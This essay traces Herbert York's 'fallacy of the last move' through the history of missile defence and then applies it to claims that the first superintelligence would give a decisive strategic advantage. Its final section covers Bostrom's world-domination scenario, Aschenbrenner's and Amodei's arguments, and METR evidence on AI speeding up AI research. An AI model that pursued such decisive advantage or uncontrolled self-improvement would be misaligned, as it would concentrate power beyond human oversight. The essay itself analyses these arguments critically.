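# Herbert York's fallacy of the last move and the argument over decisive AI advantage

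## What the fallacy of the last move is and where York's idea came from

The fallacy of the last move is the mistake of concluding that a new weapon will settle a contest without showing that the rival cannot respond effectively. The name comes from the American debate over missile defence in the late 1960s and is most closely associated with Herbert York (1921–2009), a physicist who directed weapons research for the US government before he turned against the nuclear arms race. Some people now expect the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks, to gain a lead that no other country can close. Critics object, much as York did to the advocates of missile defence, that this view does not show that rivals would be unable to respond effectively.

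York joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, before he was 21. Magraw (2009) writes in *Herbert York (1921-2009)* that he was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1952 to 1958, then co-founder and first chief scientist of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. He next became the first director of defense research and engineering, the Pentagon's research chief, under Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. His views shifted in these years. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he saw the armed services respond to the Soviet Sputnik satellite with six kinds of missile when he thought three were enough, and in 1958 he advised Eisenhower to accept a Soviet offer to suspend nuclear testing. President Carter later made him chief negotiator for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, a post he held from 1979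 to 1981. The talks made considerable progress but then collapsed.

### The missile defence debate of 1969

A country's deterrent consists of the nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. York (1970), in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*, gave the usual test, which is that the forces left after a surprise attack must still be able to destroy a large fraction of the enemy's population and industry. The American deterrent consisted mainly of land-based missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Each was vulnerable in a different way, so York did not find it credible that the Soviet Union could endanger all three at once.

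An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to destroy incoming missile warheads. It uses radar to track the warheads and try to distinguish them from decoys, and launches interceptor missiles at them. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) is one of several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at its own target. MIRVs are hard for an ABM system to defend against because each interceptor can stop at most one warhead, while the attacker can add warheads without adding missiles.

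In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system called Safeguard to protect the silos of its land-based Minuteman missiles. York spoke against it before a House subcommittee on 9 June, on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists. York (1969), in *York Testifies on ABM*, argued that Safeguard would probably not work and that it could not protect the Minuteman even if it did. He then addressed the fallback argument that deploying the system could at least do no harm, because a purely defensive weapon has no serious implications for arms control. He said this belief rested on "an error which may be called the 'Fallacy of the Last Move.'" York conceded that if deploying an ABM were the last move in the arms race, it would by definition have no effect on the race. In practice the other side would change its forces in response, as the United States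 had already done when it began work on multiple warheads after hearing of Soviet missile defences.

York also explained why Safeguard could lead both sides to build up their arms, whether or not it worked. Planners on both sides relied on worst-case analysis. Soviet planners could not tell how good the system was, so they would have to assume it worked and adjust their offensive forces accordingly. American planners would be just as unsure, so they would have to assume it did not work and would make some frantic effort to protect or replace the Minuteman by other means.

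York was attacking a claim of harmlessness here, which is narrower than the claim of victory that people now tend to associate with the phrase. Twenty years later, in *A Shield in Space?*, Lakoff and York (1989) used the idea to criticise President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield that was supposed to make nuclear weapons obsolete. In the subtitle, they accused the Reagan administration of having "Succumbed to the Fallacy of the Last Move". By then the mistake was to hope that a technology would end the contest, but in both cases the planner assumed that the opponent would not respond.

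Whether York invented the phrase is uncertain. His wording, "may be called", suggests that he was proposing a name, and Magraw credits him with fashioning the concept. But York told the subcommittee that his reasons resembled those he and other witnesses had given at earlier hearings, so he may have used the phrase before his June statement. He kept returning to the idea. The summary of his August 1969 Scientific American article, *Military Technology and National Security*, describes "the futility of searching for technological solutions" to a political problem. In his book *Race to Oblivion* (1970), quoted by Arms Control Wonk, York calls any ABM programme dangerous because "it is simply another step in the arms race".

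The science writer Ann Finkbeiner looked for the phrase's origin in March 2025, after news about AI chips reminded her of it. In *The Fallacy of the Last Move HA!*, published on The Last Word on Nothing, she recalls hearing it years before from Sidney Drell, another physicist who worked on arms control. The earliest use she could find was York's, from 1969, and she still did not know where it came from. Drell and York shared colleagues and causes (Lakoff and York thank Drell in their preface), and the phrase may well have spread by word of mouth before anyone printed it.

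Drell also illustrated the idea for Finkbeiner by comparing missile defence with the moon landing. Putting a man on the moon was a technical problem, he told her, because "the moon didn't mind being landed on". It could not send up decoys, go dark or run away. Missile defence was a human problem because if one side builds a system, the other will build countermeasures, and the first will then need an answer to those. This helps explain why York put so little trust in missile defence tests. He observed that test crews intercept American targets carrying American decoys at a time they know in advance, whereas in a war the enemy chooses the decoys and the time.

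York's idea reflected a more general pessimism about technology, which he had voiced some years earlier. In 1964 he and Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote that both sides in the arms race faced steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security. In their professional judgement "this dilemma has no technical solution". The ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted the sentence in *The tragedy of the commons* (1968), which gave it a much wider readership. In 1970 York described to senators how the United States had become more vulnerable even as its military power grew. At the end of the Second World War no foreign power could attack the country directly. By the early 1950s Soviet bombers carrying fission bombs could have caused tens of millions of American casualties, and by 1970, with thermonuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles, the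 figure was 100 million or more.

These figures show that 25 years of American technical success had not made the country safe, because Soviet engineers were succeeding as well. They do not show that American weapons caused the decline. The Soviet Union would presumably have wanted bombs and long-range missiles whatever the United States built next, and York blamed the systematic exploitation of science by both countries.

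### The inference and its missing premise

The reasoning that York objected to can be set out as follows:

Premise: Our new weapon beats everything the rival has now.

Missing premise: The rival cannot respond effectively.

Conclusion: The new weapon will settle the contest.

The stated premise is about the present and the conclusion is about the future, so the argument needs the missing premise to connect them. People who commit the fallacy leave it out, generally without noticing that they needed it. Magraw, for example, describes politicians who "unthinkingly assumed" that their measures would produce no countermeasures. Once somebody states the missing premise and argues for it, the argument no longer commits the fallacy. It may still have a false premise, but finding that out takes evidence about the weapon and the rival. Pointing out the fallacy does not refute the conclusion, because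 a badly supported prediction can still come true.

The missing premise is harder to argue for than it may look. A countermeasure is anything a rival does to cancel, evade, copy or outweigh a new capability, so showing that the rival cannot build the same weapon is not enough. Cost also matters, because a defence gives little lasting advantage if the attacker can defeat it for less than the defender spent. Lakoff and York recount that the Pentagon's own research agency reviewed the prospects for missile defence on these terms shortly before Reagan announced his initiative. It found no technical grounds for expecting a system that an enemy could not counter and that would cost no more than the offence needed to defeat it. The argument must also account for response time, meaning how long a rival needs to field an effective countermeasure once it learns of the new capability, because a countermeasure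 that arrives after the war is over has no effect on the outcome.

York argued for the missing premise himself in the case of Safeguard, by describing what an attacker could do. His testimony would be much weaker if he had only named a fallacy. The system's radars were far easier to destroy than the silos they protected, and it had few interceptors compared with the number of Minuteman missiles. An attacker could use small, inaccurate warheads to exhaust or destroy Safeguard and keep the large, accurate ones for the silos, which would be undefended moments later. The attacker also had the easier job, because an offensive warhead need do nothing until it explodes, while the defence has seconds to see through every deception and hit the right object. York allowed that a very much larger and more expensive ABM could in principle cope with exhaustion, though he doubted that it could in practice.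 An advocate of Safeguard could have answered his argument with better radars or more interceptors.

Lakoff and York sometimes went further. In 1989 they wrote that to suppose there can be a last move in a technological arms race is "to succumb to ...". Taken literally, this means that the missing premise is never true of any weapon in any race. The logic of the inference does not support such a general claim. One would have to establish it from the historical record, and even then a new kind of weapon might be an exception. The more defensible version puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts that a weapon will be decisive, and allows that someone may one day meet it.

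Under this idea, a lead can still be valuable. A country can use its lead during the response time to win a war or extract concessions, and what it does then may matter long after the rival has caught up. Responses can also fail. Missile defence was a response to the missile, and Lakoff and York judged that decades of expensive effort on it had been largely in vain. The response that worked was to build missiles and keep enough of them safe to retaliate.

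Arms races can also end or slow down. In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty that limited each to a small number of ABM launchers. York had already told the House subcommittee that an ABM might be useful as part of a major disarmament agreement, such as one that eliminated an offensive missile for every defensive missile deployed, if the agreement came before any large deployment. The other side would then have agreed to limit its response, so the defender would not have to hope that there would be none.

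### The security dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Two better-known ideas from the study of international conflict are easy to confuse with York's. In a security dilemma, a country takes steps it regards as defensive, but other countries cannot be sure of its intentions, and the precautions they take in alarm leave it no safer than before. York in effect gave senators an example in 1970. Some supporters of Safeguard had described the multiple warheads the Soviet Union was testing as a sign of preparation for a first strike, and America's own MIRVs as plainly benign. They cited the size of the Soviet warhead, which at an estimated five megatons had 25 times the yield of a Minuteman MIRV and 100 times that of a warhead on the submarine-launched Poseidon.

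York replied that destroying a silo depends much more on accuracy than on yield. The accuracy needed varies with the cube root of the yield, so a threefold gain in accuracy makes up for a 25-fold difference in yield, and a 4.6-fold gain makes up for a 100-fold difference. Missile accuracy, relative to range, had improved 400-fold in 25 years. Any cautious Soviet planner would therefore have to expect the "benign" American warheads to become capable of destroying silos before long.

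The trouble in that example comes from uncertainty about what the other side intends to do with its weapons. A government can commit the fallacy of the last move without any such uncertainty. Even if it announced that its new weapon was for defeating a particular rival, and the rival understood this perfectly, the government would commit the fallacy if it gave no thought to the rival's reply. A government that foresees every reply and arms anyway out of fear is caught in a security dilemma but has not reasoned badly. Safeguard involved both problems, since its defenders thought that a defensive system could have no serious effect on the arms race.

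In a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, each does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. Suppose each country values arming alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual arming at 2 and holding back alone at 1. Arming then yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival arms. Both countries therefore arm and end up with 2, when they could have had 3, even though neither has misjudged the other. A leader who commits the fallacy of the last move does misjudge the rival, by expecting to arm alone and keep the payoff of 4.

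Correcting that mistake may not change what the leader does. If the rival will arm anyway, arming is still better, since 2 is more than 1. But if the rival would arm only in reply, the real options are mutual restraint at 3 and mutual arming at 2, and a leader who sees this will hold back. York's arms-race argument against Safeguard assumes that the Soviet Union would behave in roughly this second way, building more if the United States deployed and less if it did not. That assumption is close to what strategists call the action-reaction thesis, the claim that each side builds weapons mainly in response to the other side's programmes. It needs its own historical evidence.

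## How well the idea fits the nuclear arms race

York told senators on 8 April 1970 that the arms race had just made "one full turn around the spiral". A Soviet ABM had led to American MIRVs, which had led to Soviet MIRVs, which were now leading to an American ABM, the Safeguard system.

### The spiral of ABM and MIRV

Soviet leaders boasted in 1962 that they had solved missile defence, and by 1965 they were deploying a system around Moscow. The United States chose MIRVs as the one certain way to get through it. By 1970 the Moscow system had about 70 interceptors, while the American plan to put MIRVs on Minuteman and Poseidon missiles would add around 5,000 warheads to those aimed at the Soviet Union. Even if every interceptor worked, which York doubted, the system would stop only about 70 of the extra 5,000, or 1.4 per cent. He called the Moscow deployment "one of history's most counter-productive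 moves". That verdict assumes that the United States would not have deployed MIRVs anyway.

The Soviet Union then began testing a package of three warheads for its large SS-9 missile. York thought the American programme had probably prompted the Soviet one. American officials projected how accurate and numerous the SS-9s might become, and concluded that the Minuteman silos needed Safeguard's protection.

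York also calculated how accurate the smaller American warheads would need to be to threaten Soviet silos in turn. A 200-kiloton Minuteman warhead with a typical miss of an eighth of a nautical mile would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying a silo. A 50-kiloton Poseidon warhead would need to come within about a sixteenth of a mile. The usual public estimate of American accuracy was a quarter of a mile, so Minuteman MIRVs would need a twofold improvement to destroy silos and Poseidon would need a fourfold one. Given the progress of the previous 25 years, neither improvement looked far off.

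An American ABM system meant for China would still have given the Soviet Union a reason to build more warheads. China might threaten a few American cities with 50 to 100 missiles, and could aim them all at one small area. Each interceptor site covered only a small part of the country, so the United States would need many times as many interceptors as China had missiles, and thousands if China used good decoys. A Soviet planner would have to assume that those thousands of interceptors might be used against whatever Soviet missiles survived an American first strike, and would ask for many more warheads than there were interceptors.

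The last link in York's spiral is weaker than the first. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) recounts that President Johnson approved an American ABM called Sentinel in 1967. Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election, and China's first hydrogen bomb gave the system an official purpose. President Nixon's administration halted Sentinel in February 1969 and brought it back in March as Safeguard, with only slight technical differences. The Soviet MIRV was therefore a new justification for a system that Johnson had already approved for domestic political reasons.

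The spiral could also reverse. Safeguard survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie, and it went on to cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. The army declared it operational in September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and it was out of service by February 1976. Spinardi takes this as evidence against the common belief that a large weapons programme cannot be stopped once spending has begun.

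### Launch on warning

York also told the senators he thought that if arms control failed, the spiral would end in a policy of launch on warning. Once officials stopped trusting Safeguard, he said, the surest, quickest and cheapest way to save the Minuteman force would be to detect an enemy launch, work out whether it threatened the silos, and fire the missiles before the incoming warheads arrived.

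This would leave a few minutes to about 20 minutes for the decision. York thought that either a computer or "a pre-programmed President" would have to make it, following a plan that analysts had written long before. Nobody would have time to check for a false alarm. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its deterrent in fixed silos, so it would be under even more pressure to adopt the same policy, and Americans would then depend on the quality of Soviet computers. Such a system must fire in time when an attack is real and never fire by accident. York doubted that anyone could be sure of both.

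The 1972 treaty limiting ABM systems removed one of the pressures York had in mind, so the next few years did not test his forecast directly. The United States later withdrew from the treaty, and the concern remains. In a 2022 article in *International Security*, the public-policy scholars Sankaran and Fetter report that Chinese leaders have raised launch on warning as a possible response to American missile defences.

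### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in March 1983, raised the same questions on a larger scale. Its planners envisaged four layers of defence, which would attack missiles while their boosters burned, as they released their warheads, as the warheads coasted through space, and as the warheads re-entered the atmosphere. If each layer stopped 90 per cent of what reached it, only one of 10,000 warheads would get through. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and if each layer stopped only half, 625 would get through.

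Lakoff and York pointed out that Soviet air defences, also built in layers, had never come close in 40 years to stopping 90 per cent of American bombers, because the US Air Force kept finding better ways to get through. They expected the Soviet Union to do the same against SDI. It could release light decoys, perhaps a hundred for the weight of one warhead, and place mines in orbit beside the American satellites. It could also build boosters that burned out in under a minute.

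Fast boosters were the hardest of these to overcome. The first SDI interceptors were to ride on satellites in low orbit, and an interceptor had to be within roughly 1,000 kilometres of a missile to catch it while the booster was burning. Since the satellites circle the earth, most would be too far away when an attack came. Lakoff and York cite three analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory who estimated what share would be close enough.

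| Missile | Interceptors in reach before the booster burns out | Interceptors in reach before the last warhead is released |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-18 (older) | 2.5% | 13% |
| Soviet SS-24 (new), American MX | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| Soviet SS-25 (new), American Minuteman | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Possible future fast-burn booster | 0% | 0% |

These shares largely determine how many interceptors the defender must add to keep up. Suppose one interceptor is enough to destroy one missile, and the attacker launches all its missiles at once from the same region. The defender must then put about eight more interceptors into orbit for each SS-18 the attacker adds, and about 43 for each SS-25.

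SDI's supporters also made arguments about cost. *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that the attacker may have had the cheaper task in the late 1960s but argued that technology had since changed this. The price of a basic computing unit had fallen from about $10 in the late 1950s to two thousandths of a cent. Cheaper computing would help the defender more, because missiles were already a mature technology, while the defence needed enormous computing power to track warheads and distinguish them from decoys. If the Soviet Union switched to fast-burn boosters, these would have to carry more fuel and fewer warheads, so it would need a larger and almost entirely new missile force. The foundation estimated that building this force would take at least ten years from the time Moscow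 learned which defence it faced.

Huber (1985) discussed other countermeasures in *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*, also published by the Heritage Foundation. A decoy would have to match a warhead's size, shape, temperature and radar signature well enough to fool several kinds of sensor for 20 minutes. If the Soviet Union hid warheads inside balloons, a weak laser pulse would push the empty balloons further than the loaded ones. The United States could protect its satellites by making them small and numerous, hiding them and changing their orbits.

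These authors did not commit the fallacy of the last move, because they argued directly that the Soviet Union could not respond effectively at an acceptable cost. Their estimate of the response time was less convincing. The SS-24 and SS-25 burned faster than the SS-18, and Soviet engineers must have been well into developing them before Reagan's speech. The Livermore analysts estimated that 20,000 orbiting interceptors could stop 90 per cent of the warheads deployed at the time, but that the forces the Pentagon expected by the mid-1990s would require about 100,000. Lakoff and York quote a Senate staff report's conclusion that the first phase of SDI "likely would be obsolete the day it was deployed".

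The Livermore analysts found some value even in a defence that the enemy can defeat. They argued that the Soviet Union was accepting smaller and less destructive forces to get past it, so the defence had reduced the threat "without firing a shot". Lakoff and York agreed that Soviet air defences had done the same to American bombers, which gave up some of their explosive power to carry jammers and other aids. But they thought negotiated cuts would probably be easier to achieve and certainly cheaper.

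In 1988 the physicists Edward Teller and Lowell Wood proposed replacing the large satellites with about 100,000 small independent interceptors called "brilliant pebbles". Wood put the cost at $10 billion, or up to $50 billion if production went badly. Richard Garwin, another physicist, had earlier considered a similar idea and noted that decoys and cheap space mines could counter it. Lakoff and York called the pebbles "Another Supposed Last Move", though they accepted that research might show the scheme was workable and affordable. The United States never deployed SDI, so neither side's predictions were really tested.

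### Golden Dome and today's missile defences

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, which the administration later named Golden Dome. It is supposed to protect the country against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of smaller powers, and its plans again include interceptors in orbit. This is a large change of aim from 2019, when the Pentagon said in an official review that the United States relied on deterrence against Russian and Chinese intercontinental missiles.

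The older system that Sankaran and Fetter examined has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and is meant mainly to stop a North Korean attack. After more than 20 years of work, the Pentagon had not shown that it could defeat simple countermeasures that cost very little compared with a nuclear-armed missile. Russia and China nonetheless cite it as a reason for building new weapons. Russian officials once described to American negotiators a worst case in which precision weapons disabled 90 per cent of Russia's deterrent, leaving so few missiles that even a small defence might stop them.

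In 2018 President Putin announced several weapons designed to get around American defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo and a missile that can attack from the south, away from the radars in Alaska. Leaders have reasons to blame a rival for what they build, and some Russian analysts say that their country's arms industry exaggerates the American threat to win larger budgets. But Sankaran and Fetter judge that these particular designs would make little or no sense except to defeat missile defences.

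Cost estimates from the 1980s are too dated to show whether Golden Dome will work. Lakoff and York put the price of a space shuttle launch at $5,000 a pound, and rockets now reach orbit for much less, as the Heritage Foundation expected. However, interceptors in low orbit still spend most of their time out of reach of any given launch site. Supporters of Golden Dome therefore need to show that the United States can add interceptors, including spares to cover for those out of reach, for less than Russia or China would spend on adding missiles or making them faster.

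### Whether the two sides were reacting to each other

The main historical objection to York is that the Soviet Union did not behave as the action-reaction thesis predicts. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne argue this at length in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), a report for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours modernising American nuclear forces. They build on the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who asked in the title of a 1974 article whether there was a strategic arms race.

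Their best evidence is the Soviet buildup after the 1972 treaty. Opponents of ABM had predicted that limiting defences would remove much of the Soviet incentive to build more missiles or fit them with MIRVs. The United States signed the treaty and then closed its only ABM site, but Soviet strategic nuclear weapons rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

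Other research also points to causes inside the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in quality, but that the size of its build-up was due mainly to its defence industry's need for steady production. At the symposium where Payne (2021) introduced the think tank's work, Trachtenberg quoted a 1972 study by Andrew Marshall of the RAND Corporation, who had found no "clear-cut, well-documented rapid action-reaction cycle".

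This is strong evidence against the belief that the Soviet Union would copy American restraint on defence. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the United States had also held back its offensive weapons, because the American MIRV programme went ahead. York had asked the senators to stop both the defensive and the offensive programmes. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries' programmes influenced each other, but object mainly to the claim that the United States led and the Soviet Union followed.

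York had never held the thesis in its simplest form. He told the senators that the early work on ABM and MIRV was not mainly a response to Soviet provocation. In 1958 a Pentagon committee listed ways to defeat the army's own planned missile defence, including decoys, chaff and multiple warheads. American missile designers began working on such methods, and the designers of the defence worked on ways to overcome them. York said the engineers extended multiple warheads into MIRVs partly because the harder problem gave them a better chance to show off their skill. The United States thus had the idea for its main countermeasure years before the Soviet Union deployed a missile defence.

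York's warning about the last move holds despite this objection, because it requires only that a rival be able to respond. The response may be late, unexpected or made for the rival's own reasons. Several of the critics' own examples fit this description. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that when the United States froze its Minuteman force at 1,000 silos, the Soviet Union could design its missiles around a known number of targets. The Soviet general Nikolai Detinov, whom Payne cites, said the ABM treaty freed resources for new missiles with MIRVs. In both cases Soviet planners took account of an American decision and did what suited them. Americans who had expected restraint in return had misjudged the rival, much as the advocates of Safeguard had.

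A rival may already be developing something that will counter a new weapon. The SS-25's designers started work before SDI existed, but the missile would have made SDI's first interceptors far less useful. Someone who predicts that a weapon will be decisive has to consider everything the rival may have by the time the weapon is deployed, including what the rival would have built anyway.

### The American atomic monopoly

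From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. If any nuclear lead could have been decisive, it should have been this one, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the West should use the lead. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, reports that Russell proposed in October 1945 that a new confederation of nations should compel the Soviet Union to join, by war if necessary. Russell repeated the call in various forms until 1948. Lackey reconstructs his argument as the utilitarian one that a war in which both sides used the bomb would become likely once the Soviet Union had it, and that an immediate one-sided war would do less harm than a two-sided war later.

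Russell told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb within a few years, and he wanted the West to act before then, so he did not commit the fallacy of the last move. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, came much closer to it. He predicted that the Soviet Union would not have the bomb before 1965, if ever, and his prediction was widely accepted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

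Russell misjudged the strength the United States already had. He believed that American bombs would make a war short, but the United States had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and at most 50 in 1948. It also could not count on delivering them. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the strategic bomber force failed to get off the ground, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the next year, no bomber completed its mission as planned. An official American study in 1949 concluded that even 100 accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey therefore thinks that an atomic attack in 1948 would have killed great numbers of Russians and left the Soviet Union in control of continental Western Europe.

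The Soviet Union thus had an effective response, its very large army, before it had a bomb. Russell could not have known the size of the American stockpile, which was among the best-kept secrets of the time, but Lackey thinks he should have allowed for his ignorance. The episode does not show that a monopoly on a new weapon can never be decisive. With several hundred bombs and reliable bombers, the United States might have been able to impose terms in those four years, but its monopoly ended before its arsenal was large enough.

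### The end of the Cold War

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, eight years after Reagan announced SDI. Some of SDI's supporters believe it helped cause the collapse by forcing the Soviet Union into a competition it could not afford. At the symposium that Payne introduced, Trachtenberg said that SDI and Reagan's wider build-up had "been credited with" helping to cause it. If SDI did contribute, an arms programme helped to end the contest even though the United States never deployed the weapon.

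To support this claim, one would need to show that SDI caused the Soviet Union to spend much more than it otherwise would have. Trachtenberg gave no figures for this extra spending. He also said that the Soviet Union kept expanding its forces both before SDI was announced and after the United States had scaled it back, which suggests that SDI made little difference to Soviet plans. It is hard to argue both that Soviet arms spending did not follow American programmes and that an American programme drove it to ruinous levels. SDI was also a smaller change than the speeches implied. Lakoff and York put its budget for 1984 to 1989 at just over $17 billion, but the Pentagon had already planned to spend $14 billion on missile defence research in those years.

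Even if the claim is true, SDI would have worked because the Soviet Union responded and could not bear the expense. That would be an exception to the view that no arms programme can end a contest, and it would show that the cost of a response matters as much as its technical success. It would not mean that missile defence had beaten the missile, because Russia inherited a Soviet deterrent that could still destroy the United States and has kept building weapons to get past American defences.

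## Why some expect the first superintelligence to be decisive

The American atomic monopoly did not last long enough to be decisive. People who expect superintelligence to be different think its first owner would become powerful much faster. The usual term for the lead they have in mind, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a lead in technology and other things large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom thought that whether one project gains such a lead depends heavily on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The first project to get there will probably have no close competitor if this takes days or weeks, but several projects are likely to advance side by side if it takes decades.

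In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies and to give their supplies a high defence priority.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

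Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main analogy, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

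Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories would build the weapons. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be enough, because the first superintelligences might shut down an opponent's forces by hacking alone.

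A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War, but a one-year lead would equal only ten years of ordinary progress.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, and use it to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing.

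Amodei still wants that lead, but he now also wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to keep up. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, quotes his warning that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. By this reasoning, American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. The Chinese state newspaper's article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope of widening the American lead over the next three to five years, "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important".

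In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI. Such limits would restrain the process that is supposed to turn a small lead into a large one.

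### The four premises

The argument for a decisive lead needs four premises:

Premise 1: AI research done by AI turns a small lead into a large one.

Premise 2: The leader can turn that lead into usable military power.

Premise 3: The rival cannot copy, block or offset that power within its response time.

Premise 4: The leader can and will use the interval to prevent any later response.

People who commit the fallacy of the last move leave out premise 3. Aschenbrenner states it and gives reasons for it, so accusing him of the fallacy does not answer his argument. A critic has to show that one of the premises is false or badly supported. Shorter versions of the argument are more open to the charge of fallacy. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative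 For The U.S. To Win* (2026). That follows only if the United States could not catch up or respond in some other way.

Together, premises 3 and 4 imply that a move is the last one only if the leader can disarm the rival, or bind it to terms it cannot escape, faster than the rival can respond. The leader has to build the new weapons, deploy enough of them, decide to use them, and then disarm or bind the rival. The rival can start to respond as soon as it learns what is coming, which may be before the weapons exist.

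An example shows what can and cannot be inferred about this condition from a lead in AI. One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for the evaluation organisation METR, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a seven-month lead is 1.9 doublings, so the leader's AI can do tasks about 4 times as long as the rival's. If using AI to do AI research cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, the same lead would be 3.9 doublings, and the tasks would be about 15 times as long.

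The gap in capability can grow without the rival falling further behind in time. Suppose the leader's progress speeds up when its AI reaches a certain level, and the rival's speeds up in the same way when it reaches that level seven months later. The gap in task length grows from 4 times to 15 times, but the rival still reaches every level seven months after the leader. The leader has the same seven months to disarm the rival, but more capable AI to do it with. The delay grows only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stops the rival from speeding up when it reaches the same level.

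Neither 4 nor 15 measures military power. METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check, and being able to do tasks 15 times as long does not mean an AI can produce 15 times as many drones. Models also do worse where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A plan for disarming a nuclear power would be even harder to check, because nobody would know whether it worked until they tried it.

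### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Automating AI research is a plausible way for the first premise to hold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, this automation compresses many years of progress into months. There is now also some direct evidence for the premise.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.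 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which may mean that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

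A separate estimate supports this view. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, research may not go twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

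Some of the acceleration may instead come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, and the arrival of these models seemed to be the best explanation. They improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the first came out in 2024, during the period METR used for comparison, so they are unlikely to explain all of the more recent speed-up.

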